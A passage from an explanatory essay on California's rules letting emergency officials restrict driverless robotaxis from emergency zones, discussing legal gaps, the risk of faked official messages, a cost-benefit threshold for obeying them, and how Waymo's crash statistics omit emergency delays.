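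It suits moving or sudden emergencies less well. A car at 48 kilometres per hour covers 1.6 kilometres in two minutes, so a robotaxi a kilometre away could reach the fire before the company has to act. The law also sets no deadline for the cars to leave. An ambulance moves through a city too quickly for an official to mark out each street ahead of it, and the patrol cars on Interstate 280 were a moving roadblock, with no fixed area to mark. A planned construction closure would not normally count, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. The DMV's requirement for closures is much looser: companies must keep their maps up to date and consider reliable public information where appropriate.

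The duty to issue a direction is also weaker than a ban. The California DMV (2026) had earlier proposed that no driverless car could operate in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed it. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped this wording after commenters objected that it went further than the law. Sierra Daily News nevertheless describes a zone that cars may not enter and must leave. A company could comply with the wording of the section by sending the direction on time, even if its cars are slow to obey and a fire crew still finds a robotaxi in the road.

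Under the final rule, a restriction expires at the end of its stated period unless an official extends it, whereas the draft would have kept the area closed until an official reopened it. If a fire lasts longer than expected and the officer in charge is too busy to extend the restriction, cars may return too early. Under the draft, cars might have kept avoiding a street long after the crew had left because everyone had forgotten to reopen it.

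### False messages

The law's definition of emergency officials includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders, and is expressly not limited to them. They can use any commonly available means of communication. This helps in a crisis, when a firefighter may have only a telephone, but it also makes a message easier to fake. The section does not specify how a company should verify the sender. A company has 30 business days to give a new sender the information needed to use the system. That information could include a password or a dedicated number, but the law does not require either.

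Someone impersonating an official could clear robotaxis from a district, strand their passengers or crowd the cars into neighbouring streets. A genuine official could also misuse the power, for example by keeping the cars away from a protest that their cameras might record. The section requires the assessment to be reasonable but sets no other limit on the size of the area or the length of the restriction, and it provides no appeal procedure. Companies must certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but the certification may not cover a false geofencing message, because the message would reach the company rather than the car.

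Stricter checks would take time when seconds matter. The earlier switching rule helps to show how much doubt a company should tolerate. Suppose that obeying a message delays 20 cars by a minute each, which adds 1,200 points at one point per second. If the company ignores a real message, one car delays a fire engine by five minutes, which adds 3,000 points at 10 points per second. The penalty for a false alarm is then 1,200 points and the penalty for a miss is 3,000 − 1,200, or 1,800, so the company should obey whenever the probability that the message is real exceeds 1,200/(1,200 + 1,800), or 40%.

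A sensible company would therefore obey a restriction at once and verify it afterwards, since it can cancel a false one within minutes. Before obeying an order to move a particular car, however, the operator should confirm that the caller is at the scene and has looked round and under the car. After the Cruise crash in 2023, moving the car was the dangerous act, and a false or mistaken instruction could not be undone.

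Messages can also fail by accident. An official may give the wrong junction, draw the area too small or forget to send the message. Like Waymo's blackout updates, the messages also depend on connections that an earthquake could cut. A car that cannot recognise cones and flashing lights would then have no backup, so cars would still need the improvements that NHTSA demanded even with official messages.

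### Fewer crashes and uncounted delays

Waymo's safety record looks much better than these incidents suggest. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This figure is more informative than a video of a single mistake for someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo or cross the road in front of one. But the figure depends on which human drivers Waymo counts as comparable, since crash rates differ between freeways and city streets and between cities.

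The federal crash counts cannot be used to check the comparison, because they combine all the companies and don't show how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. According to the State Assembly's paper, driverless vehicle companies have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to NHTSA since 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious.

Waymo's figure covers only crashes that injure people. It leaves out a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, even if the patient dies, and a car that tries to pass a police roadblock but hits no one. Even crashes at emergency scenes would hardly change it. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.18, which is 82% fewer. If one mile in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes on those miles at ten times the average human rate,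 their overall rate rises to only 0.181, and the reduction still rounds to 82%.

A city might reasonably accept some delays to its ambulances in return for far fewer crashes, but it needs to know how many delays there are to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. California now requires companies to report each time a driverless car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. However, a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. If a robotaxi stands in front of a fire engine for five minutes and then moves off by itself, the company does not have to report it as an immobilisation.
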